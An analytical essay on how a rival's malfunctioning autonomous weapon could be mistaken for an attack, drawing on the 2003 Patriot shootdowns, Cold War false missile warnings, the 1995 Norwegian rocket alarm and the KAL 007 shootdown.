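# When a rival's AI weapon malfunctions and looks like an attack

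## The argument that a rival's predictable weapons make a state safer

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, and it can do something its owner did not intend. In one of the best-documented errors by a highly automated weapon, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If an autonomous weapon makes an error near a rival state's forces, the rival has to decide whether it has suffered an accident or an attack. Some analysts therefore argue that a state should want its adversary's autonomous weapons to be predictable, because an unpredictable one could pull both sides into a fight that neither government chose.

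### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an air defence system whose computer tracks objects by radar, classifies them and helps to engage them with interceptor missiles. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' work on such systems, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The Army wanted the automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to work through an engagement step by step.

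On the night of 22 March a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. The Patriot battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, and the battery crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the RAF inquiry found that the computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's transponder, which identifies friendly aircraft by answering a coded radio query, did not answer, probably because it had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted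 identification mode that all coalition aircraft used.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them on generic threats rather than false alarms, and had taught them to engage early and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this isolation "autonomous" operation, which does not mean automatic fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew made the decision to launch, but they relied on a machine's classification that they had little means of checking.

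Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby, so that batteries could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone brought a launcher back to ready. On 2 April, in Hawley's account, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could generate such "ghost tracks". The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare, but they were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor picked up a US Navy F/A-18 with its seeker, and the pilot died.

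US Central Command gave a different account. According to its summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. Each report made the other operators more confident in their own identification, and the command centre then ordered the launch.

Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one. This incident comes closest to a mistaken retaliation, because the pilot took a machine's behavior for a threat and attacked a side that meant no harm.

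Ding counts all three incidents among 12 Patriot engagements in the war. Hawley counts the two shootdowns among 11, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The Defense Science Board instead considered the millions of times a battery might observe a friendly aircraft, since coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the presence of about 60 Patriot units. With that many opportunities for error, an error rate of one in a million is enough to bring aircraft down.

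### The same error between enemies

The British inquiry treated the Tornado's loss as an error throughout. Its board had the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from American witnesses, and acknowledged that it could not have reconstructed events so accurately without the US Army's help. Even so, the summary came out fourteen months after the crew died. Central Command took more than twenty months to release its findings on the F/A-18.

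Suppose the battery had stood on a disputed border and the aircraft had belonged to the state on the other side. That state would have its own radar plots, and perhaps the wreck if it fell on its side of the border. The battery's owner would tell it that a computer had made a mistake, and some months later that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", that investigators had found no negligence and that nobody would be disciplined. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command reached those findings about the Tornado. Nothing suggests that they were dishonest, but the same findings from a hostile government would look like a cover-up.

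The F/A-18 shootdown would be even harder to explain, because American accounts differ on whether the command post ordered a launch or only told the batteries to get ready, which is what a victim would most want to know. They also differ on punishment. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted, while Hawley recalls an Army board recommending a reprimand for the officer. The Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. If a weapon's owner cannot answer these questions with its own logs and witnesses, an enemy has little chance of answering them in the hours it has to choose a response.

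### The terms

In this argument, a malfunction is any engagement or movement that a weapon's owner did not intend, whether it results from a fault, an unforeseen situation or enemy interference. Ding notes that people usually define a software failure more narrowly, as code that does not meet its requirements. By that standard, the computer that classified the Tornado did not fail, because the aircraft met the criteria. The wider sense is close to the definition of failure in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. That definition, borrowed from a US Defense Department directive, includes jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and battlefield situations that nobody anticipated.

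Escalation is accidental when a conflict grows because of an act that the side responsible did not intend, as could happen if a patrol drone fired on a ship its owner never selected. It is inadvertent when that side intended the act but did not know that it crossed the other side's red line. A government might cause this by sending the drone over a reef in the mistaken belief that its rival tolerates such flights. Many writers do not distinguish the two. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence website, uses "inadvertent" for the consequences of machine error. The distinction matters because clearer red lines would help prevent inadvertent escalation but would not stop a drone from firing by mistake.

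A victim has to establish whose weapon or software caused the incident (attribution of origin) and whether anyone in authority meant it to happen (attribution of intent). The British quickly learned whose weapon had destroyed the Tornado and needed an inquiry only to find the causes, whereas the F-16 pilot got the origin wrong. A mistaken retaliation is a military response to an unintended strike that the victim believed was deliberate.

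### The five premises

The pieces of the argument come from several authors. Put together, they run as follows.

1. Autonomous weapons will sometimes strike something that nobody chose.
2. The victim sees the effect of the strike and not its cause.
3. Victims tend to infer that somebody meant it.
4. A state that believes a strike was deliberate is likelier to answer it with force.
5. A rival that controls its weapons well has fewer such strikes, and can explain the ones it has more credibly.

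So, other things being equal, a state runs less risk of an unwanted war when its rival's autonomous weapons are predictable.

The claim that autonomous weapons will sometimes strike targets nobody chose has the firmest support. UNIDIR bases it on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system, operators cannot see how all the parts affect one another. If the system is also tightly coupled, there is no slack between one event and the next, so a small fault can spread before anyone understands it. Training, careful design and redundant parts have not prevented catastrophes in such systems. Human supervision is also an imperfect safeguard. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, reports research in which people with an automated aid did better than unaided people when the aid worked but worse when it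 erred, even though they could overrule it.

Ding resists the idea that such accidents are inevitable. He grants that ghost tracks were hard to foresee, but operational testing had already shown that a Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, and the Army neither corrected the flaw nor covered it in operators' training. Ding blames a procurement process that left feedback from soldiers until the design was nearly finished. His objection helps the larger argument, because if accidents were wholly inevitable, a rival's care over its weapons would make no difference. The argument requires that malfunctions can be reduced but not eliminated, and the Patriot record fits that fairly well.

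Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that machine error is worse than human error because weapons of the same type can share a flaw. When one soldier misjudges a target, the next may judge better, but a situation that causes one weapon to fail may cause every other weapon of that type to fail in the same way, and many could fail at once before anyone intervened. Scharre worries mainly about mass fratricide, in which weapons attack their own side. If they hit the other side instead, the repeated failures would also mislead the victim. An officer trying to tell an accident from an attack would naturally check whether it had happened once or in several places at the same time, and a shared software flaw would produce the same pattern as a planned operation. Something somewhat similar happened in Central Command's version of the F/A-18 shootdown, in which several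 stations made the same mistake and each took the others' reports as confirmation.

*AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is the main source on why a victim may not know what caused an apparent attack. They ask how a government should interpret an autonomous system firing on its forces, which might be a signal from the rival's leaders or an accident. In their view the doubt remains even when the system works as designed, because an outsider cannot know whether its programming matched what any commander wanted at that moment. A human officer can follow an instruction such as "defend our claims but don't start a war", but the AI systems of 2021 could not. Horowitz and Scharre concede that the problem is old, since governments have never been sure that a rival's troops were acting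 on their leaders' wishes.

However, a government that could not tell a malfunction from an attack might wait. The argument therefore needs a reason why doubt would lead a government to assume hostility, and the political scientist Robert Jervis gives one in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Drawing on psychology and diplomatic history, he argued that governments tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised, planned and coordinated than it is. Officials know how much of their own policy results from muddle, bargaining between departments and subordinates who do as they please. They see mostly the outcomes of a rival's policy, so they look for a plan that would have produced them and treat accidents and coincidences as part of it.

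Jervis's historical episodes show that the tendency exists, but not how strong it is or how often officials resist it, and they concern human agents. With machines, the tendency could be stronger or weaker. A weapon that does only what its program prescribes can't disobey orders, so a victim may attribute its strike directly to the government. But the victim's own machines also break down, so it may find a malfunction the easiest excuse to believe. An essay in The Forge takes the more pessimistic view that people are likelier to read errors as intentional in times of high tension, but supports it mainly with one case, Iran Air flight 655.

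Much of the literature simply assumes that a state is more likely to respond forcefully to a strike it believes was deliberate. This claim is only about likelihood. When Iran destroyed an American Global Hawk surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump ordered a strike, then called it off less than an hour before it was due because he was concerned about proportionality and escalation. The United States turned to cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries instead. A year earlier, Israel had shot down an armed Iranian drone in Israeli airspace and then hit the Syrian airbase the drone had come from. That exchange grew until Russia stepped in. Both cases appear in The Forge, and neither Iranian act was a malfunction. Belief in hostile intent is evidently one of several reasons for using force, so the others may remain even if that belief is removed.

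The argument assumes that a rival with better control over its weapons will make fewer unintended strikes and can better explain those that happen. For Scharre, control means that the operator can predict what the weapon will do in its actual environment, including when it will fail, and can step in when it departs from what the operator intended. A state that can predict how its weapons will behave can keep them out of places where they would fail. It can also tell its rival beforehand what to expect, so that a departure stands out. In the CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre suggest direct military-to-military channels for this, as one of several confidence-building measures, which are arrangements between rivals that make their actions easier to interpret. Others have proposed a formal agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems.

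A state's ability to intervene also affects whether others believe its explanation. Some autonomous weapons operate without a radio link, so nobody can recall them after launch. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which was fought after a peace treaty had ended the War of 1812, because news reached the armies too slowly. A government that apologises while its drones are still attacking will not persuade many people. But a plea of malfunction may sound less plausible from a state whose weapons are known never to fail, so predictable weapons could cause fewer accidental strikes while making those that do happen harder to explain convincingly.

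### What "other things being equal" leaves out

Even if every premise holds, making a weapon more predictable can weaken a state's defences, as it did with the Patriot units. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force withdrew the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They shot down no more friendly aircraft. But ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission, and Hawley judges that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. By luck, no more missiles came. A state that expects to be outgunned might not accept weaker defences in return for predictability.

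Helping a rival with safety and testing may also help it fight, because a weapon that does what its owner intends is usually a better weapon. Horowitz and Scharre still list sharing civilian research on AI safety among the possible measures, but they put more weight on the danger that each side will cut testing short because it fears the other will deploy first. On that account, a government that wants its rival's weapons to be predictable should consider whether its own haste is encouraging the rival to rush testing.

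### Where the evidence lies

The drones that strayed into Poland and Latvia in 2025 and 2026 help show how weapons end up where nobody sent them and how quickly a victim can identify their owner. Korean Air Lines flight 007, Iran Air flight 655 and the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade help show whether governments mistake error for intent. The missile that India accidentally launched into Pakistan in 2022 is evidence about whether a government's beliefs about intent affect its use of force, and about how much an owner's explanation is worth. Experiments with officials can compare human and machine errors while holding the rest of the situation fixed, which history does not allow. When AI agents carry out cyberattacks that no state ordered, victims must work out both origin and intent without a wreck to examine. The oldest evidence comes from officers who, several times between 1979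 and 1995, received false warnings of a missile attack and had to judge them before they could know the cause.

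## False warnings of missile attack, 1979 to 1995

Officers who watch for nuclear attack have often had to judge within minutes whether a warning was real. The American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 and the Soviet alarm of September 1983 came from faults in the warned country's own computers or satellites, and there was no missile. In 1995 Russian radar operators saw a real rocket, which scientists had launched from Norway, and took it for a possible attack. Only the 1995 alarm closely resembles one caused by a rival's malfunctioning weapon, because a foreign rocket really was in the air and the Russians had to work out why. The other three still matter here because they show what makes an officer doubt a warning.

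### How the American system checked a warning

After the alarms of June 1980, two US senators investigated the warning system. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), explains that satellites looked for the heat of a missile's motor and ground radars then tracked the missile. The two kinds of sensor relied on different physical effects, so a false detection by one would probably not be repeated by the other. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado analysed the data and sent the results to command posts at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and one of the radars also sent data directly to those command posts.

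A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine less. Duty officers discussed a suspicious signal on a conference call known as a missile display conference. If they could not rule out a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have included the president. In the eighteen months to the end of June 1980, officers held 147 display conferences about signals of a possible threat to North America. Four alarms went on to a threat assessment conference, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. A government hit by an autonomous weapon for the first time would not have the practice these officers had with signals that came to nothing.

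### The test data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command showed a mass Soviet attack. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulation got into the live display, though nobody established exactly how. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

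Defence Secretary Harold Brown sent President Carter an explanation of the false alarm, which William Odom (1979), a White House military aide, forwarded with a covering note in *NORAD False Alarm*. The display had shown more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches, which was inconsistent with a real attack. A threat assessment conference dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm, so nobody called the president. By then, precautions had begun. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, reports that ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

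Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but other accounts disagree. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, writes that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) also describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs. A later posting by the National Security Archive gives the total on the screens as 1,400 missiles and quotes a conclusion at NORAD, eight minutes in, that an attack was under way. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes, or with NORAD officers telling Senator Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. Brown was reassuring a president and NORAD was answering a critic, so their accounts probably make the episode look more orderly than it was.

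The alarm also worried Moscow. On 14 November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign, partly because the Soviet news agency had repeated its argument. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on the Soviet Union, thought that the United States could hardly blame the Soviets for worrying. The eventual American reply called the message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Odom may have been right about the propaganda, but Jervis would also have predicted his reaction, since Odom knew that the Americans had blundered and still assumed that the Soviet complaint was part of a plan.

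### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The command post telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still ordered the alert crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, because bombers have only minutes to escape an attack. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

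Hart and Goldwater list three reasons why every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any sequence a real launch would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD briefing paper (Budura 1980), also notes that large counts such as 200 and 2,000 appeared suddenly. The precautions continued for a while anyway. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, sent to the Pentagon, the president's command aircraft taxied into position for take-off. Its counterpart in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

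The cause was a 46-cent chip. To check its communication lines, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip failed and replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its own staff saw nothing wrong. On 6 June, to find the fault, they ran the computers in the same configuration. The false attack appeared again, and bomber crews started their engines a second time. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, blamed poor management and unsuitable computers for the system's wider failings, much as Ding blames procurement for Patriot's. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of money.

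One of these alarms may have come within a minute of reaching the president. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, recounted that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back and was about to call Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 fits the later date because it contains only 2s and zeros, but 250 does not. On either date, a senior official believed the warning and began to think about retaliation, until information from a second set of sensors stopped him.

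Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people evaluated the data at every step and only people could order a response. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, considers this conclusion too reassuring. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, or if there had been a serious crisis, officers might have been more nervous and launched the bombers. The Pentagon's reassurance also covered only American safeguards. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and start one of their own, a defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good.

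### Petrov's warning of September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded an early-warning bunker south of Moscow. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, then of four more. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused the false alarm. Political tensions were already high. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, and as Forden and colleagues note, the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike under cover of a NATO exercise.

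Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. According to Physics Today, he thought that the United States would open a nuclear war with a barrage big enough to cripple the Soviet Union, which five missiles would not do, and he also distrusted the satellites. The more reliable ground radars showed nothing, but they would have detected real missiles some minutes after the satellites, so the lack of a radar detection cannot have meant much at first. An American missile would have taken roughly half an hour to arrive, and Petrov had to decide what to tell his superiors well before then.

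Petrov seems to have stopped the alarm early, when several other people could still have stopped it. According to Chatham House, the London think tank, a report of a real attack could have led to a preliminary command, which would have made the chain of command ready to pass on a launch order, but the leadership would still have had to give that order. The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war therefore assumes that his superiors would have believed a warning of five missiles from an unproven system and acted on it before the radars could check. Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, traces the Soviet plan for an integrated system of radars and satellites to about 1972, so the design did not rely on satellites alone. Frightened leaders might still have acted sooner than the system's designers intended.

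### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from Norway's northwest coast to study the northern lights. It flew north and reached an altitude of 1,453 kilometres, according to the US military's European Command, EUCOM. Russian officers at the Olenegorsk radar station detected it, and its size, speed and trajectory led the Russian system to mistake it for a missile attack, according to Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020). NTI's *When Yeltsin Reached for the Nuclear Briefcase* reports that the scientists' side had given notice of the launch, but the message was never passed up the Russian chain of command.

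The alert lasted a few minutes and reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, the device he would use to communicate with his commanders in a nuclear attack. The next day, in a statement that the Nuclear Museum reproduces, he told the press that he had used the briefcase for the first time and that he and the military had followed the missile's path from beginning to end. Tracking the flight gave them evidence that the warning was false, because they could see that the missile was not heading for Russia.

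Peter Pry, an American military adviser, thought that no leader of a nuclear power had ever come closer to an immediate decision to launch. In the BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026), Podvig rates the incident three out of ten and suggests that officials may have staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin a day later. The Russian expert Vladimir Dvorkin saw no danger at all. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress that there had been some sort of alert, but not a full strategic one. The sceptics seem to have the stronger case, since the main evidence for the briefcase scene is what Yeltsin himself told reporters, and officials in Moscow quickly saw their mistake. But Dvorkin goes too far, because the alarm went off even though relations were unusually good and somebody had sent a notice.

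In March 1980, the Soviets launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that launches from there were not unusual. But the American warning system projected that one of the missiles might land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, and that was enough for a threat assessment conference. The Americans knew what Soviet tests normally looked like, so they worried only about the unusual part of the exercise. This supports the view that a predictable rival is easier to read, although it also means that a single departure from the pattern gets more attention.

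### Why officers disbelieved the warnings

A second sensor provided the main evidence that the warnings of November 1979 and June 1980 were false. It would have helped much less in 1995, because a real rocket shows up on every working sensor. Independent sensors can confirm that an object exists, but the Russians had to work out this rocket's purpose from its path.

Petrov relied on the size of the reported attack, which was too small to fit his idea of what a rational enemy would do. This reasoning works when a fault produces small or scrambled numbers, as happened with the satellites and the chip. It would not have worked in November 1979, because the data on the screens came from a simulation of the sort of massive raid that American officers had trained for.

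The effect of political calm is harder to assess. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes officers' scepticism in 1979 to low tension. But officers dismissed the June 1980 alarm just as quickly, when relations were much worse after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Petrov dismissed his alarm at one of the tensest moments of the Cold War. Calm may have less effect on whether officers recognise a false alarm than on what leaders would do if one lasted ten minutes longer.

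If an officer had believed a false alarm and a nuclear war had followed, there would be no list of false alarms that ended well. The record therefore shows that officers can get this right under pressure, but not how likely they are to do so.

### When a weapon has already hit something

In 1980, a second sensor showed that no missiles were coming. If a rival's drone has sunk a patrol boat, the damage is real, but a second sensor can still help trace where the drone came from and show whether the rival's other forces are moving. Checking for those movements comes closest to what the sensors did for NORAD. A government that planned an attack would normally prepare for the response, so a rival whose ships are all in port probably did not plan one, though a rival that wanted only to send a warning might not prepare.

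The size of an attack is a weaker clue to a malfunction than it was for Petrov, who reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. States do fire single shots to test or warn each other, so one isolated strike by an AI weapon could plausibly be deliberate. If a shared software flaw made many drones fire at once, as Scharre fears, the size of the attack would wrongly suggest that it was deliberate. Incoherence is a more reliable clue. Officers distrusted the 1980 data because the numbers followed no logic, and a strike on something of no military value might raise the same doubt.

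Compared with the people who handled these false warnings, the victim of a rival's malfunctioning weapon mainly lacks knowledge of the machine. Strategic Air Command could telephone NORAD and ask what its screens showed, and Petrov knew that Soviet warning systems were patchy. Somebody hit by a foreign weapon can't inspect its software and may know little about how often it fails. Advance notice could supply some of that knowledge, but only if it reaches the people watching the radar, which did not happen in 1995.

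A government hit by a rival's malfunctioning weapon has more time to decide than officials had during the false missile warnings. On 3 October 1979, a radar mistook a decaying rocket body for a missile launched off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom later told Brzezinski in a memo that he had wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes". After the alarm of June 1980, Odom urged in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* that the United States become able to absorb an attack and respond at a time of its choosing. A government that has lost one patrol boat can usually do that already. But NORAD's officers had nothing left to respond to once they knew the warnings were false, whereas this government has dead sailors and, even if it accepts the rival's plea of malfunction, must explain to its public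 why it isn't responding.

The people nearest the strike have the least time. Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the decision about whether the country was under attack from the response, but a patrol boat crew that sees another boat sink has to handle both at once. Strategic Air Command could also protect its bombers by starting their engines, which crews could switch off again, while a boat's crew may have no way to protect itself except to shoot.

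## Korean Air Lines flight 007, 1983

On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before the Petrov false alarm, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Seoul via Anchorage, and killed all 269 people aboard. The airliner had strayed into Soviet airspace because its crew had set the autopilot wrongly, and Soviet commanders mistook it for an American spy plane. The United States in turn treated the Soviet mistake as deliberate and accused the Soviets of knowingly killing civilians.

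### How the airliner left its route

Soviet divers recovered the flight recorders in 1983, but Russia did not hand the tapes over until January 1993. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, then investigated a second time. According to ICAO's *Summary of Findings and Conclusions*, nothing suggests that the crew ever knew they were off course.

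The autopilot could hold a compass heading selected by the crew or follow the inertial navigation system (INS), which calculates an aircraft's position from its own movements and steers it along a programmed route. If the crew selected the INS when the aircraft was more than 7.5 nautical miles (14 km) from that route, the INS stayed on standby and the aircraft kept its old heading. Three minutes after leaving Anchorage, flight 007 was on a magnetic heading of about 245 degrees, which it held for more than five hours, until the attack. ICAO concluded that the crew had either never switched to the INS or switched when the aircraft was already too far from the route.

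The aircraft gradually drifted north of its planned path, passing 12 nautical miles north of the beacon at Bethel, in western Alaska, then 60, 100 and 160 miles north of three successive points on its ocean route. It was some 360 miles off course by the time it reached Sakhalin, an island off the Soviet Pacific coast, according to Sayle's *Closing the File on Flight 007* (1993).

The crew missed the error partly because no light in this cockpit showed that the autopilot was in heading mode. The INS was working and signalled each waypoint when the aircraft drew level with it, however far off to the side, so the crew's position reports looked normal. Other instruments did show the error, and the weather radar could have shown them the coast of Kamchatka where they expected open sea. About twenty minutes before the attack, the crew of another Korean airliner, supposedly just behind on the same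 route, asked why the two aircraft were meeting such different winds. After a pause, the reply was "maybe it can be so." ICAO suggests that repeated changes of time zone had tired the crew. Some critics thought the flight had strayed deliberately, but the voice recorder captured a relaxed crew chatting about other things, and the first officer seemed bored.

Other crews had made the same mistake. ICAO reviewed 101 reports of INS errors from an American safety database, and almost 12 per cent involved a crew that had not noticed the autopilot was holding a heading. In one case ICAO describes, from May 1983, the aircraft had gone 250 nautical miles off its track. Flight 007 had left Anchorage with a defect in one of its compass systems, but ICAO found that no malfunction had caused it to leave its route. Like the Patriot computer that classified the Tornado, the autopilot followed its settings,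 and the people relying on it did not realise what those settings meant.

### How Soviet commanders identified it

An American RC-135, a reconnaissance version of the Boeing 707, was circling northeast of Kamchatka that night. According to a White House statement published by the State Department (1983), the United States routinely flew there in international airspace to monitor Soviet compliance with arms treaties, and the Soviets knew of these flights and tracked them. The RC-135 and the airliner never came closer than 75 nautical miles to each other, but Soviet radar operators plotted them as a single track. Air defence commanders assumed the aircraft heading towards them was the RC-135 because its movements and the radio traffic resembled those of earlier intrusions.

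When the radars lost contact, the plotters drew the aircraft's track curving south, as past intruders had flown, and fighters went after it in that direction. Nine minutes later it reappeared, still flying steadily southwest, and the fighters could not catch it. An airliner on autopilot flies like that, but commanders on Sakhalin were still told that an RC-135 was coming. At 17:52 Universal Time the steady track raised doubts there, and somebody asked whether the aircraft might be Soviet. The first recorded suggestion that it was an airliner came at 18:17.

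The checks that followed were poor at telling an RC-135 from a 747. The fighter pilot could not identify the aircraft in the dark, so his controllers suggested that four vapour trails would mean an RC-135, but a 747 also has four engines. He queried it with a Soviet electronic identification system and got no reply, but a foreign airliner would not have replied either. When an officer said it might be a passenger aircraft, a commander reasoned that an aircraft flying without lights could not be one. A minute later the pilot reported that its lights were on. The order to destroy it lapsed for a few minutes, and ground control told the pilot to make it land.

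The interceptor pilot flashed his lights and fired his cannon. He later said that he had no tracer rounds, which would have made the burst hard to see at night, but Russian defence officials told ICAO that interceptors routinely carried some. Nobody on the Soviet side tried to call the airliner by radio. By chance, Tokyo had just cleared flight 007 to climb from 33,000 to 35,000 feet, and the Soviets interpreted the climb as evasion. The aircraft was about to leave Sakhalin's airspace when the command again ordered its destruction at 18:22, and a missile hit it four minutes later. ICAO judges that time had become the most important consideration and that some doubt about the aircraft's identity apparently remained.

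The pilot, Gennadi Osipovich, has given incompatible accounts of what he knew. In interviews with the Russian newspaper Izvestia, summarised by ICAO, he said he had no idea that it was a passenger aircraft. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revisiting Korean Airlines Flight 007* reports that he later told The New York Times, "I knew this was a civilian plane," but added that a civilian type is easily converted to military use. Even if the second account is true, he may not have thought he was killing passengers, since he could have believed the Boeing was spying. The ground recordings are better evidence of what the commanders believed, because they date from that night.

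This episode complicates the argument that a predictable rival is safer. In March 1980, the Americans stayed calm about most of an exercise because they were familiar with Soviet missile tests. Over Kamchatka, however, Soviet officers were used to American flights that they regarded as hostile, which gave them a ready explanation for an unrelated aircraft. Osipovich recalled that American military aircraft had intruded many times that year. If a rival's drones regularly probe a border, the victim may mistake a stray drone for another probe.

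### What Washington said and what it knew

The first American intelligence reports were cautious. In a telegram, the National Security Agency (1983) said that Soviet activity "may represent hostile action" against a South Korean airliner. Secretary of State George Shultz went much further the same day, charging that the Soviet pilot had known he was shooting at a civilian plane. On 4 September President Reagan told congressional leaders that there was "definite proof" of an intentional attack on a civilian airliner. A day later he said that no pilot could have mistaken the plane for anything else.

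By then American intelligence had reached a different view. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets May Have Erred on KAL Jet* reports letters from State Department official J. Edward Fox to Congressman Lee Hamilton. Fox wrote that by the second day officials had concluded that for most, if not all, of the flight, the Soviets thought they were pursuing an American reconnaissance aircraft. He added that the Soviets "probably were not certain" what they were shooting down. But he defended Reagan's early statements, arguing that the Soviets had a duty to identify the aircraft and made little effort to do so.

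Nobody has established whether Reagan read the estimates. There were also reasons to believe the worst. In 1978 Soviet forces had fired on another Korean airliner, and American officials maintained that the pilot had recognised it as civilian. Moscow also did not admit the 1983 shootdown at first. Time's *Turning on the Heat* reports that it did so within hours of the American ambassador playing a recording of the Soviet pilots at the United Nations. Moscow then claimed that the airliner had been on a spying mission. By 20 September, the CIA (1983) was reporting Soviet claims that the highest levels of the American administration had directed the scheme.

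Jervis would have expected both accusations. Each government explained the other's conduct as a plan from the top, although the evidence points to a tired crew and hurried officers. Intelligence analysts in Washington quickly corrected the mistake, but their finding did little to change what the government said. Shultz had already made his accusation in public, and Reagan repeated it on 4 and 5 September, after the analysts had reached their view. After a strike by a malfunctioning weapon, a government may likewise commit itself to an explanation before its own experts have finished, and then keep to it.

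### Errors in a repeated game

Game theorists have used the shootdown as an example of noise, meaning errors in carrying out a move or in reading the other player's move. Their usual model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. With the standard payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

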